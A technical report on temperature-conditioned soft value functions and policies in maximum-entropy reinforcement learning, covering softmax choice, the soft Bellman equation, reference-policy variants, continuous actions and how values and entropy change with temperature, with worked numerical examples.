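# Temperature-conditioned soft value functions and policies: training one policy across a range of rationality levels

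## Sequential decisions, random choice and the meaning of temperature

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. An ordinary value function estimates how much reward the agent can expect from a given situation. A soft value function adds a bonus for acting unpredictably, and a number called the temperature sets the size of that bonus. As the temperature rises from near zero to very large, the best behaviour changes from ordinary optimal play to nearly random choice. A temperature-conditioned soft value function takes the temperature as an input, so one trained neural network can cover this whole range.

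Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) named these functions in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*. They wanted an adversary whose competence they could raise gradually while a simulated robot learned to withstand it. To build it, they combined two older ideas, reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness and value functions with an extra input.

### States, actions and values

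The standard model of a sequential decision is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s and picks an action a. The environment returns a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a (the Markov property). A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent aims to maximise its total reward over time, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

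Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the value function of a policy as the discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s if it follows that policy throughout. The action-value function is the same expectation when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. Write V(s) and Q(s, a) for these quantities under an optimal policy. They satisfy the Bellman equation:

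Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)], with V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a.

Here E[·] is the average over possible next states. Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Going left gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Going right gives no immediate reward but leads to a state whose only action gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, going right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the fork is worth 1.8 and the agent should go right. With γ = 0.4, going right is worth only 0.8, so left is better. The equation replaces a sum over an indefinite future with a relation between one step and the next. This is why many learning algorithms move an estimate of Q slightly towards the right-hand side, one observed transition at a time.

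A finite Markov decision process always has at least one deterministic optimal policy, as Murphy notes, because the agent can take the action with the highest Q in each state. The reason for using a random policy must therefore come from outside the ordinary objective. For example, an agent that is still learning has to try actions it does not yet rate highly, and a modeller may want to imitate someone who makes mistakes.

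### Entropy and the softmax rule

Entropy measures how unpredictable a policy is in a given state:

H(π(· | s)) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), summed over the actions.

Entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. With two actions and natural logarithms, the maximum is log 2, about 0.69.

The softmax rule, also known as the Boltzmann policy, turns action-values into probabilities:

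π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ), where the sum runs over all actions a′ and τ > 0 is the temperature.

Take two actions worth 1 and 0. At τ = 1 the exponentials are e ≈ 2.718 and 1, so the better action has probability 2.718/3.718, or about 0.73. The same arithmetic at other temperatures gives:

| Temperature τ | Probability of the better action | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 |
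| 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

A hundredfold increase in temperature takes the agent from almost always choosing the better action to choosing the two actions almost equally often. The better action remains more likely at every positive temperature.

One justification for the softmax rule is that its probabilities maximise expected value plus τ times entropy. In the example at τ = 1, always taking the better action scores 1 + 0 = 1, and tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19. The softmax policy scores 0.73 + 0.58 = 1.31, the highest possible score. So the temperature both divides the action-values in the softmax and sets how much expected reward the agent will give up for each extra unit of entropy. In a sequence of decisions, the agent also has to count the entropy bonuses it will collect later, which requires a "soft" version of the Bellman equation.

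The ε-greedy rule adds randomness more crudely than softmax. It takes the action that looks best, except that with probability ε it picks uniformly at random. Murphy tabulates both rules for two actions, with ε = 0.1 and τ = 1. When the actions are worth 1 and 9, ε-greedy takes the worse one 5 per cent of the time and softmax almost never does. When they are worth 4.90 and 5.10, ε-greedy still takes the worse one 5 per cent of the time, while softmax takes it 45 per cent of the time. Softmax therefore errs most often when the actions are close in value and its errors lose little reward. Its probabilities also change smoothly with the estimates. If the estimates shift from 4.90 and 5.10 to 5.05 and 4.95, the probability of the first action rises from 45 to about 53 per cent under softmax, but jumps from 5 to 95 per cent under ε-greedy.

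### Temperature and the scale of rewards

The softmax depends only on the ratio Q/τ. With two actions, the odds in favour of the better one are exp(gap/τ), where the gap is the difference between their values. Doubling every reward doubles the gap, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. For example, the better action has probability 0.88 when the values are 2 and 0 at τ = 1, and also when they are 1 and 0 at τ = 0.5. Adding the same constant to both values doesn't change the odds, because the constant cancels.

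Temperature is thus measured in units of reward, so "the agent has temperature 1" is meaningless without the reward scale. With rewards measured in dollars and τ = 1, an agent choosing between a dollar and nothing takes the dollar 73 per cent of the time. If we measure the same rewards in cents and leave τ at 1, the odds that it takes the dollar become e^100 to one, even though the choice is the same.

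The equivalence between changing the temperature and rescaling the rewards also holds for sequences of decisions. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou et al., 2018) omits the temperature from most of its equations because dividing every reward by the temperature has the same effect as including it. Rescaling the rewards can therefore change the optimal policy, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not.

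A single observed choice probability determines only the ratio of the value gap to the temperature, so it is not enough to infer a person's temperature. A player who picks the worse of two moves 27 per cent of the time may be fairly careless about a large difference in value or quite careful about a small one. The inverse temperature, 1/τ, can therefore serve as a measure of rationality only while the reward scale stays fixed.

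### Why softmax choice counts as bounded rationality

Game theorists use the same formula to describe decision makers who err. A fully rational player always takes the best available action, while a boundedly rational one favours better actions but does not always choose the best. The softmax approaches full rationality as τ falls to zero and uniformly random play as τ grows without limit. Reddi and colleagues rely on both limits. When every player in a game uses the softmax to respond to the others, the outcome is a quantal response equilibrium.

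Temperature describes a player's mistakes with a single number. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024) treats this as an advantage, because a program can estimate one number from an unfamiliar player's moves in a single game. However, the softmax model assumes that players rank actions correctly and make only random errors. No positive temperature fits someone who consistently prefers the worse of two actions, perhaps because they misunderstand the rules. In this literature, "rationality" means how consistently a player picks the higher-valued action, without the wider meanings it has in philosophy or psychology.

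### Soft actor-critic and its single temperature

The best-known algorithm built on the entropy bonus is soft actor-critic (Haarnoja and colleagues, 2018). It handles continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints. For these actions, the sum in the softmax becomes an integral that is generally intractable, so the algorithm trains two kinds of network. A critic estimates action-values, including the bonuses for later randomness. An actor outputs a simpler distribution, usually a bell curve for each action dimension, and training brings it as close as possible to the softmax of the critic's values.

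Early versions needed a hand-picked temperature (or reward scale) for each task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that too large a temperature leaves the policy too random, and that too small a one makes it nearly deterministic and forfeits the benefits of the bonus. A good initial temperature can also become unsuitable during training. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) explains that the scale of the action-values often changes a good deal as the policy improves. By the ratio argument above, the policy's randomness then changes even if the temperature is fixed.

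The usual remedy comes from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. The user specifies a target for the average entropy, and the algorithm finds the temperature that achieves it. After each update of the critic and the actor, it takes a small step to reduce

J(τ) = τ × (average entropy of the policy − target entropy).

If the policy is more random than the target, the bracket is positive and the step lowers τ; if the policy is too predictable, the step raises τ. The constraint applies to the average over states, so the agent can act more randomly where the best action is unclear than where it is obvious. The default target is minus the number of action dimensions, for example −6 for a simulated running robot with six controls. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions. A target of −1 per dimension gives about as much spread as a uniform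 choice over an interval of width 0.37, when the full range of the control is 2. Haarnoja and colleagues compared automatic tuning with a version whose temperature they had tuned separately for each environment. In simulated locomotion tasks, with five training runs per method, they found that automatic tuning worked well in every environment.

Automatic tuning solves a different problem from temperature conditioning, though the two are easily confused. The tuner changes the temperature during training, but the networks receive only the state and the action as inputs. They track the solution for the current temperature and overwrite the solutions for earlier ones. When training ends, the user has a single policy, fitted to the last temperature the tuner reached, with no input for selecting the policy that would be optimal at another temperature.

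### Value functions with an extra input

The missing input has a precedent in *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015), which proposed a single function V(s, g) that takes the goal g as well as the state s. An agent may need to know a state's value for many different goals, such as reaching each square in a maze, and learning a separate value function for each wastes effort because nearby goals have similar values. The simplest design joins the state and goal into one input vector. Another passes each through its own network and combines the resulting vectors, for instance with a dot product. When trained to imitate known values, this second design can learn about ten times faster with a suitable two-stage procedure. The idea has since spread to industrial control, where the goal is often a setpoint for the plant to track (*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement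 Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, 2025).

Schaul and colleagues tested how far such a network generalises. In a small grid world, they trained it on a random half of the possible goals, and it gave useful values for the other half. In a four-room maze, they trained it only on goals in three of the rooms and tested it on goals in the fourth. The policy scored about 24 per cent, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100. The network generalised much better to goals that lay between familiar ones than to goals in an unfamiliar room. Training also tended to become unstable when the network had to learn from its own estimates of later values, as reinforcement learning usually requires.

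Temperature fits this scheme well because, like a goal, it changes the reward but not how the environment works. A stored transition (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) is therefore equally valid evidence at every temperature, so the same experience can train the whole family of policies. Unlike a goal's reward function, which is fixed, the entropy bonus depends on the agent's policy, which changes with τ and as the agent learns.

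### Notation

Notation varies across papers. From here on, τ is the temperature, as in the softmax formula above, and 1/τ is the inverse temperature. Q(s, a, τ), V(s, τ) and π(a | s, τ) are the soft action-value, the soft value and the policy when the temperature is an input.

| Work | Symbol | Meaning there | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddi and colleagues | τ in general, α for the adversary, β for its opponent | Temperature | None needed |
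| Haarnoja and colleagues | α | Temperature | τ = α |
| Haarnoja and colleagues | τ | Rate at which a slow-moving copy of the critic follows the critic | Unrelated |
| Mahlau and colleagues | τ, under the name "temperature" | Inverse temperature | Take the reciprocal |

The last row is the easiest to misread, because it uses the same word and symbol as this report with the opposite meaning. In Mahlau and colleagues' work, a "temperature" of 0 means uniformly random play and an infinite one means a perfect best response. Their setting of 10, which represents optimal play in one of their tournaments, is a temperature of 0.1 in this report's notation.

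## Soft value functions with temperature as an input, and the policy that follows

### The definitions and their origin

Reddi and colleagues define three functions that take the temperature as an input, in Corollary 4.2 of their paper. For a finite set of actions, the definitions are:

Q(s, a, τ) = R(s, a) + E[γ(R₁ + τH₁) + γ²(R₂ + τH₂) + …]

V(s, τ) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a, τ)/τ), summed over the actions

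π(a | s, τ) = exp((Q(s, a, τ) − V(s, τ))/τ)

R₁ and H₁ are the reward and the policy's entropy one step later, R₂ and H₂ are the same two steps later, and so on. From the next step onwards, the agent follows π at the same temperature τ. The original has an integral instead of the sum because its simulated robots choose continuous forces.

The formulas come from soft Q-learning, an algorithm that Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*. Their first theorem contains the same three expressions, but the user picks a constant temperature before training. Reddi and colleagues made the temperature an input to the functions, just as universal value functions take a goal as an input. This is a small mathematical step because the theorem already holds at every positive temperature, but in practice one network now has to represent the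 solutions for all of them.

Q(s, a, τ) includes the entropy bonuses of later steps but not the bonus for the current step. Mahajan and Seymour (2026) explain in *Soft Q(λ)* that this is because the agent has already chosen a, so the current bonus cannot depend on it. V(s, τ) includes the current bonus because it is the value of the state before the agent chooses.

The definitions also look circular, since Q depends on the later policy and the policy depends on Q. We can resolve this by solving the choice in a single state as if Q were known, then finding the Q consistent with that solution.

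### Deriving the policy in one state

Fix a state and a temperature, and suppose the agent knows the action-values Q_a. It chooses probabilities p_a to maximise expected action-value plus τ times entropy:

Σ p_a Q_a − τ Σ p_a log p_a, subject to Σ p_a = 1.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, works through this problem at a temperature of 1, and the same steps work at any other. A Lagrange multiplier η handles the constraint: subtract η(Σ p_a − 1) from the objective and set the derivative with respect to each p_a to zero. This gives

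Q_a − τ log p_a − τ − η = 0.

Solving for p_a gives exp(Q_a/τ) times a factor that is the same for every action. The probabilities must sum to 1, so that factor is 1/Z, where Z = Σ exp(Q_a/τ). The result is the softmax rule:

p_a = exp(Q_a/τ)/Z.

To find the score that this policy achieves, take logarithms, which gives log p_a = Q_a/τ − log Z, and rearrange:

Q_a − τ log p_a = τ log Z, for every action a.

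The objective is the average of the left-hand side over the actions. Since the left-hand side is the same for every action, the maximum is τ log Z, the log-sum-exp in the definition of V. Replacing τ log Z with V and solving for p_a gives exp((Q_a − V)/τ), the policy in the corollary.

This solution is the only maximum because entropy is strictly concave. The derivation does not need to impose p_a ≥ 0. As *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) notes, the slope of the entropy becomes infinite at the edge of the set of allowed probabilities, so giving a little probability to an action that has none always increases the objective.

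Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) call the difference Q_a − V the soft advantage in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*. Dividing the soft advantage by the temperature gives the log-probability of the action. With action-values of 1 and 0 at τ = 1, V is log(e + 1) ≈ 1.31, so the soft advantages are −0.31 and −1.31. Their exponentials are the action probabilities, 0.73 and 0.27.

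### The soft Bellman equation and its single solution

In a sequence of decisions, the action-values are no longer given. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state:

Q(s, a, τ) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′, τ)], with V(s′, τ) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′, τ)/τ).

This soft Bellman equation is the ordinary one with the maximum replaced by a log-sum-exp. Choosing well in each state separately gives the best policy overall, as Haarnoja and colleagues (2017) show with an improvement argument. They prove that switching from any policy to the softmax of its soft action-values in every state never lowers the soft action-value of any action in any state. A policy that is not the softmax of its own soft action-values can always be improved this way, so the optimal policy must have the softmax form.

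The equation has exactly one solution at each temperature, as long as γ is below 1. The proof compares two candidate solutions whose action-values differ by at most ε. Adding ε to every action-value in a state raises the log-sum-exp by exactly ε, and raising any action-value never lowers it, so the candidates' soft values also differ by at most ε. Discounting reduces this bound to γε on the right-hand side of the equation. Each candidate equals its own right-hand side, so the largest difference between them is at most γ times itself, which is possible only if that difference is zero.

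The same argument shows that the soft value function can be computed by starting from any guess, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ, whatever the temperature. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce it a hundredfold.

The optimal policy at each positive temperature is also unique, wherever the agent starts, as Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. A temperature-conditioned network therefore has a single target policy at every τ > 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a unique optimal policy, because an agent can divide its choices among tied actions in any proportion.

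The condition on the discount matters more here than in ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) lets the discount depend on the action and gives an example with one state and two actions. The safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.5. The risky action has a reward of −25 and a discount of 2, so everything after it counts double, as with a compounding investment. The ordinary optimal policy always plays safe and has a value of 20. The softmax policy gives the risky action some probability at every step, and above a temperature of about 2.6 (Pitis gives the threshold as an inverse temperature of 0.382) the soft Bellman equation has no finite solution. A network trained on temperatures both below and above that threshold would have nothing to converge to at the higher temperatures.

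### Temperature as a constant part of the state

We can also treat the family of problems, one for each temperature, as a single problem whose state is the pair (s, τ). Taking action a moves s to s′ with the usual probabilities and leaves τ unchanged. The soft Bellman equation above is then one equation for one function on the enlarged state space.

Dividing by the temperature makes this plainer. Write U for Q/τ. The equation becomes

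U(s, a, τ) = R(s, a)/τ + γ · E[log Σ exp(U(s′, a′, τ))].

The entropy bonus now has a weight of 1 everywhere, and τ affects only the reward. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) uses this rescaling in a proof, where the rescaled equation has a unique solution at each temperature. Algorithms and convergence proofs for a single temperature therefore also apply to the enlarged problem. However, the range of temperatures must have a positive minimum, or the rescaled rewards have no upper limit.

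This is formally one problem, but it consists of a separate problem for each temperature. The equation for τ = 1, for example, has no terms that involve any other temperature. Someone who stored the values in a table with ten temperatures would do ten separate calculations, and an error in one would not affect the other nine.

Temperatures share information only through the network's weights. The same weights produce the outputs for τ = 1 and τ = 1.1, so an update at one temperature also changes the estimate at the other. This reduces the training needed if the true values vary smoothly with τ and the network can represent them. The soft Bellman equation does not correct the network at temperatures missing from training, so its outputs there depend on how it interpolates or extrapolates.

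Holding τ constant also assumes that the agent's temperature will stay the same in the future. Q(s, a, 1), for example, counts later bonuses as if the agent will always act at a temperature of 1. If someone lowers the temperature halfway through an episode, the values before the change are based on later behaviour that will not occur. Correcting this would require a rule for how τ changes, which would link the temperatures in the equation. Reddi and colleagues avoid the problem in their adversarial training by drawing a temperature and keeping it for a whole batch of steps.

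### A worked example

The simplest sequential problem has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. Both actions lead back to the same state, and γ = 0.9. Writing V for the soft value at temperature τ, the two action-values are 1 + 0.9V and 0.9V. The common term 0.9V comes out of the log-sum-exp, which leaves

V = 0.9V + τ log(1 + exp(1/τ)), and therefore V = 10τ log(1 + exp(1/τ)).

Repeated substitution gives the same answer. At τ = 1, each round replaces V with 0.9V + 1.313. Starting from zero, the estimates are 1.31, 2.50, 3.56 and so on, approaching 13.13.

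The expected discounted reward is 10 times the probability of the better action, because the discount factors 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10. The rest of the soft value consists of entropy bonuses:

| Temperature τ | Soft value V | Reward collected | Entropy bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 13.1 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 74.4 | 5.2 | 69.2 |

The agent at τ = 10 has by far the highest soft value and collects the least reward. The soft value at each temperature measures performance on a different objective, so comparing soft values across temperatures does not show which policy collects more reward. A user of a temperature-conditioned network has to measure reward separately, for instance by running the policy at several temperatures.

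In this example, both actions lead to the same state, so the gap between their values is 1 at every temperature, and the policy is the same as for a single choice. In most problems, actions lead to states with different opportunities for later bonuses, so the gap changes with τ. Haarnoja and colleagues (2017) stress that this differs from ordinary Boltzmann exploration, which randomises the current choice but does not steer the agent towards states where it can also vary its later choices.

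Economists use a model, called dynamic discrete choice, in which the large bonuses at τ = 10 are real benefits rather than an accounting device. At every step, each action's reward gets a random extra amount, which the agent sees before taking the action with the best total. These amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that arises in the study of extremes. Kang proves that when they have an average of zero and a scale of 1, this model has the same action-values and choice probabilities as the entropy-bonus model at τ = 1. By rescaling, a Gumbel scale of τ matches a temperature of τ. In this model, the 69.2 in the table is what the agent gains by taking whichever action has the larger random amount. We cannot tell from a record of states and actions which model is right, so evidence that people choose by softmax does not show that they value unpredictability.

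### Replacing the entropy bonus with a reference policy

The entropy bonus treats every listed action alike, so the policy depends on how the list was drawn up. Pitis derives the softmax and the entropy bonus from a set of requirements, including that the odds between two actions must not depend on which other actions are available. He also shows where this requirement gives poor results. Suppose a language model chooses among 11 responses of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The softmax gives each response the same probability, so the paraphrases together receive about 91 per cent and the one distinct alternative about 9 per cent.

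A reference policy, π_ref, removes the dependence on the list by setting default probabilities. The agent no longer receives a bonus for entropy. It pays a penalty of τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference:

KL = Σ π(a | s) log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)).

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The Lagrange argument goes through as before, as *Advantage Matching* (2026) shows, and gives

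V(s, τ) = τ log Σ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a, τ)/τ)

π(a | s, τ) = π_ref(a | s) exp((Q(s, a, τ) − V(s, τ))/τ).

The equation Q(s, a, τ) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′, τ)] stays the same. In the example of the 11 responses, a reference that gives each paraphrase probability 1/20 and the distinct response probability 1/2 produces an even split between the two ideas.

The odds between two actions are now the reference odds multiplied by exp(gap/τ). Suppose the reference in the one-state problem takes the worse action 90 per cent of the time. At τ = 1 the odds in favour of the better action are e/9, so the agent takes it 23 per cent of the time. At τ = 0.1 the odds are e¹⁰/9, and the agent takes it more than 99.9 per cent of the time. An action with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability at every temperature, however valuable it is. Pitis notes that this version, which penalises leaving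 a reference policy, is the most common in practice, including for training language models on human feedback.

With a uniform reference over n actions, the KL divergence equals log n minus the entropy. The penalty is then the old entropy bonus less a fixed charge of τ log n per step. This is why *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025) describes a uniform reference as standard entropy regularisation up to an additive constant. In the one-state problem the charges add up to 10τ log 2, so

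V = 10τ log((1 + exp(1/τ))/2).

| Temperature τ | Soft value with entropy bonus | Soft value with uniform reference | Reward collected in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 13.1 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 74.4 | 5.1 | 5.2 |

Both versions give the same policy at each temperature, but with the uniform reference the soft value stays on the scale of the rewards, which may make it easier for one network to represent over a wide range of temperatures.

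The two versions can recommend different behaviour when the agent influences how long an episode lasts or how many actions it will have available. The total difference between the versions then depends on what the agent does, so it no longer cancels. With two actions and τ = 10, the entropy version adds a bonus of up to 6.9 to the reward at every additional step, and the agent may prolong an episode just to collect it. The uniform-reference version never adds a bonus to the reward.

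### Continuous actions

When the action is a force or an angle, the policy is a probability density and the sum over actions becomes an integral:

V(s, τ) = τ log ∫ exp(Q(s, a, τ)/τ) da.

Haarnoja and colleagues (2017) state explicitly that the integral must be finite. It is infinite if the rewards are bounded and the action can be any real number, because the agent could spread its choices ever more widely and collect unlimited entropy. Restricting actions to a bounded range avoids this.

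With finitely many actions, entropy is never negative and the soft value is at least as high as the best action-value. Neither is guaranteed for densities. In a continuous version of the one-state problem, the agent picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a as its reward, again with γ = 0.9. The soft value is then 10τ log(τ(exp(1/τ) − 1)). At τ = 0.1 the agent mostly picks numbers near 1 and collects a total discounted reward of 9.0, but the soft value is only 7.7. The density is so narrow that its entropy is about −1.3 per step, which makes the entropy bonus negative.

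The entropy of a density also depends on the units of the action. If we express the same control as a percentage from 0 to 100, the entropy rises by log 100, or about 4.6, at every step. At τ = 1 this adds 46 to the soft value but doesn't change the behaviour. The reference-policy version avoids this problem because it uses the ratio of two densities, so the units cancel. Jhaveri and colleagues use that version for general action spaces. They also give an example in which it misses the best action. If the only rewarding action is exactly 0.5 and the reference is uniform between 0 and 1, the agent has probability zero of choosing that action, so the soft value is zero at every temperature even though the best action earns 1.

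Computation is the larger difficulty. The integral rarely has a formula, and drawing actions from the exact softmax density is hard even when Q is known. Soft Q-learning estimates the integral by sampling actions from a convenient distribution and averaging exp(Q/τ) divided by the sampling density. This estimate is unreliable at low temperatures. If one action is worth 1 more than another, its exp(Q/τ) is about 22,000 times as large at τ = 0.1, so a few high-value samples determine the average. At τ = 10, it is only 1.1 times as large. To select actions, soft Q-learning trains a second network that converts random noise into approximate samples from the softmax.

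Soft actor-critic, the method that Reddi and colleagues adopt, avoids the integral by fitting its bell-curve actor to the softmax. Each update reduces the KL divergence from the actor to the softmax, and Haarnoja and colleagues (2018) note that the unknown constant Z doesn't affect the direction of the update. The critic estimates the soft value as the average of Q − τ log π over the actor's choices. If the actor matched the softmax exactly, Q − τ log π would equal V for every action, as derived above. For any other policy, the average is lower than V by τ times the KL divergence from the actor to the softmax.

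A conditioned actor-critic therefore learns the soft values of the policies it can represent, which may be lower than the optimal values in the definitions. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right. At a low temperature, the exact policy has two separate peaks, and a single bell curve can only cover one of them or spread across both, which gives probability to actions that hit the obstacle. At a high temperature, the exact policy is nearly flat and the two peaks matter less. A single network can therefore approximate the exact policy better at some temperatures than at others.

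Richer policies reduce this error but create other problems. Diffusion policies, which build an action by removing noise in many small steps, can represent several peaks, but their entropy is intractable. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* replaces the entropy with a lower bound. Another approach uses no actor and samples actions by Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves an action uphill on Q/τ and adds random noise. In a two-dimensional test, *Direct Soft-Policy Sampling via Langevin Dynamics* (2026) found that the basic sampler hardly responded to the temperature. Even at temperatures where actions should have been near-optimal, the samples stayed scattered or stuck around inferior peaks. Adding noise at several scales to the value function eased the problem.

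## How values and behaviour change with temperature

The soft Bellman equation defines a separate problem at each temperature, but the solutions are closely related. A network has to learn how they change with temperature, and we can work out much of this without solving any particular problem.

### The soft value is convex in temperature

Fix a start state s and a policy that stays the same at every temperature. Let G be the expected discounted reward that the policy collects from s, and B the expected discounted sum of its entropies. Its score at temperature τ is G + τB, a straight line in τ with slope B. The soft value is the best score that any policy can reach:

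V(s, τ) = the largest G + τB over all policies.

Plotted against τ, V is the upper envelope of a set of straight lines, so it can only bend upwards and is therefore convex.

At any given temperature, the optimal policy's line touches this edge and lies on or below it everywhere else. The optimal policy is unique at each positive temperature, so only one line touches there, and V has the same slope as that line. This slope is the optimal policy's expected discounted entropy. The policy also changes as τ rises, but this has no first-order effect on V because the policy was already optimal.

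The one-state example confirms this. Differentiating V = 10τ log(1 + exp(1/τ)) with respect to τ gives 10 log(1 + exp(1/τ)) − 10p/τ, where p is the probability of the better action. At τ = 1 this is 13.13 − 7.31 = 5.82, which matches the entropy bonuses' total of 5.8 at that temperature. The tangent line at τ = 1 gives a soft value of 13.71 at τ = 1.1. The true value is 13.72, slightly above the line because V is convex in τ.

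With a reference policy, each policy's objective is G − τK, where K is its discounted KL divergence from the reference. V is therefore again convex in τ, but it decreases as τ rises.

### Entropy rises and reward falls

The slope of a convex function never decreases, so the optimal policy's discounted entropy never falls as τ rises. To see what happens to the reward, take two temperatures τ₁ < τ₂ whose optimal policies have rewards G₁ and G₂ and entropies B₁ and B₂. Each policy scores at least as well as the other at its own temperature, which gives

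τ₁(B₂ − B₁) ≤ G₁ − G₂ ≤ τ₂(B₂ − B₁).

The left-hand side is never negative, so the hotter policy never collects more reward than the colder one. If the two policies have equal entropy, they also collect equal reward. Otherwise, the reward lost per unit of entropy gained lies between τ₁ and τ₂. In the one-state example, raising τ from 1 to 10 lowers reward by 2.06 and raises entropy by 1.10, a loss of about 1.9 per unit of entropy.

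These results concern totals from the start state. But the entropy in a single state can fall as the temperature rises, as an example below shows.

### How large the bonus can become

Let V(s, 0) be the ordinary optimal value. With finitely many actions, |A| of them,

V(s, 0) ≤ V(s, τ) ≤ V(s, 0) + τ log|A|/(1 − γ).

The lower bound holds because an ordinary optimal policy earns V(s, 0) in reward and its entropy bonuses are never negative. The upper bound holds because no policy can earn more than V(s, 0) in reward or have more than log|A| entropy per step, and the discount factors sum to 1/(1 − γ).

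With ten actions, a discount of 0.99 and τ = 1, entropy adds at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ) = 2.30 × 100, or about 230, to the soft value. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the discounted sum of rewards is at most 100. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) therefore gives soft values a range of 0 to (1 + τ log|A|)/(1 − γ), which is 0 to 330 here. Entropy accounts for 70 per cent of that range at τ = 1 and 96 per cent at τ = 10.

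The policy depends on small differences between large action values. An error of 1 per cent in a value of 230 is 2.3. If the error affects the value of only one of two actions, it changes the odds between them tenfold at τ = 1.

The entropy bonus can also change which behaviour is optimal. In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) built a chain of five positions in which the agent gets a reward of −0.05 per step until it reaches the right-hand end, where the episode stops. The agent picks a number between −1 and 1, and only numbers of 0.8 or more move it right. Choosing uniformly at random has an entropy of about 0.7, which at τ = 0.2 gives a bonus of 0.14 per step. This outweighs the 0.05 penalty, so the agent does better by never finishing. Over nine training runs, soft actor-critic with this fixed temperature made hardly any progress. When the researchers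 let the episode continue at the goal, so that the agent collected bonuses there as well, it learned to go there and stay.

The same thing happened in a more natural task. A simulated two-legged robot learned to do the splits and stay on the ground, which prolonged the episode and let it collect entropy bonuses without walking. By two million steps, the automatic tuner had made the bonus very small, but the robot still had not unlearned this behaviour.

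Avoiding the exit is optimal in the chain above a temperature of roughly 0.07, where the bonus for near-uniform choice exceeds the step cost, so this behaviour would not be a training failure in a temperature-conditioned network. Someone who raises the temperature to get a walker that heads for the exit clumsily may instead get one that avoids it.

### Temperature and reward scale are interchangeable

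The equivalence between temperature and reward scale can now be written as an exact identity. With a subscript on V for the reward function,

V_R(s, τ) = τ · V_{R/τ}(s, 1).

Dividing every reward by τ changes a policy's G to G/τ and leaves its B unchanged. Since G + τB = τ(G/τ + B), every policy's score at temperature τ is τ times its score in the rescaled problem at temperature 1. The same policy is therefore best in both. *On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes* (Smirnova and Dohmatob, 2019) uses the one-step version of this identity, for the log-sum-exp in a single state.

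In the one-state example at τ = 10, the rescaled rewards are 0.1 and 0. Their soft value at temperature 1 is 10 log(1 + e^0.1) = 7.44, and multiplying this by τ gives the 74.4 found earlier.

Conditioning a function on temperature therefore also conditions it on reward scale. Suppose someone trains a network on temperatures from 0.1 to 10 and then doubles every reward. The network already contains the solutions for the new rewards at temperatures from 0.2 to 20. To get the solution at τ = 1, the user enters 0.5 and doubles the resulting values, but leaves the policy unchanged. This works only when all rewards change by the same factor, so it doesn't apply if a robot's reward for speed doubles while its penalty for energy use stays the same.

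Given the identity, a network could predict either V or V/τ. V stays bounded near τ = 0 but grows in proportion to τ at high temperatures, while V/τ levels off at high temperatures but generally grows like 1/τ near zero. The scale of either quantity therefore varies widely over the full temperature range, which makes training harder.

### Very high temperatures

As τ grows, the entropy term outweighs any difference in reward, and the optimal policy approaches the policy with the highest discounted entropy. If every state offers the same number of actions and episodes never end, that policy is uniformly random. V then approaches a straight line in τ. In the one-state example, the line is 5 + 6.93τ. At τ = 10 it gives 74.3, while the true value is 74.4.

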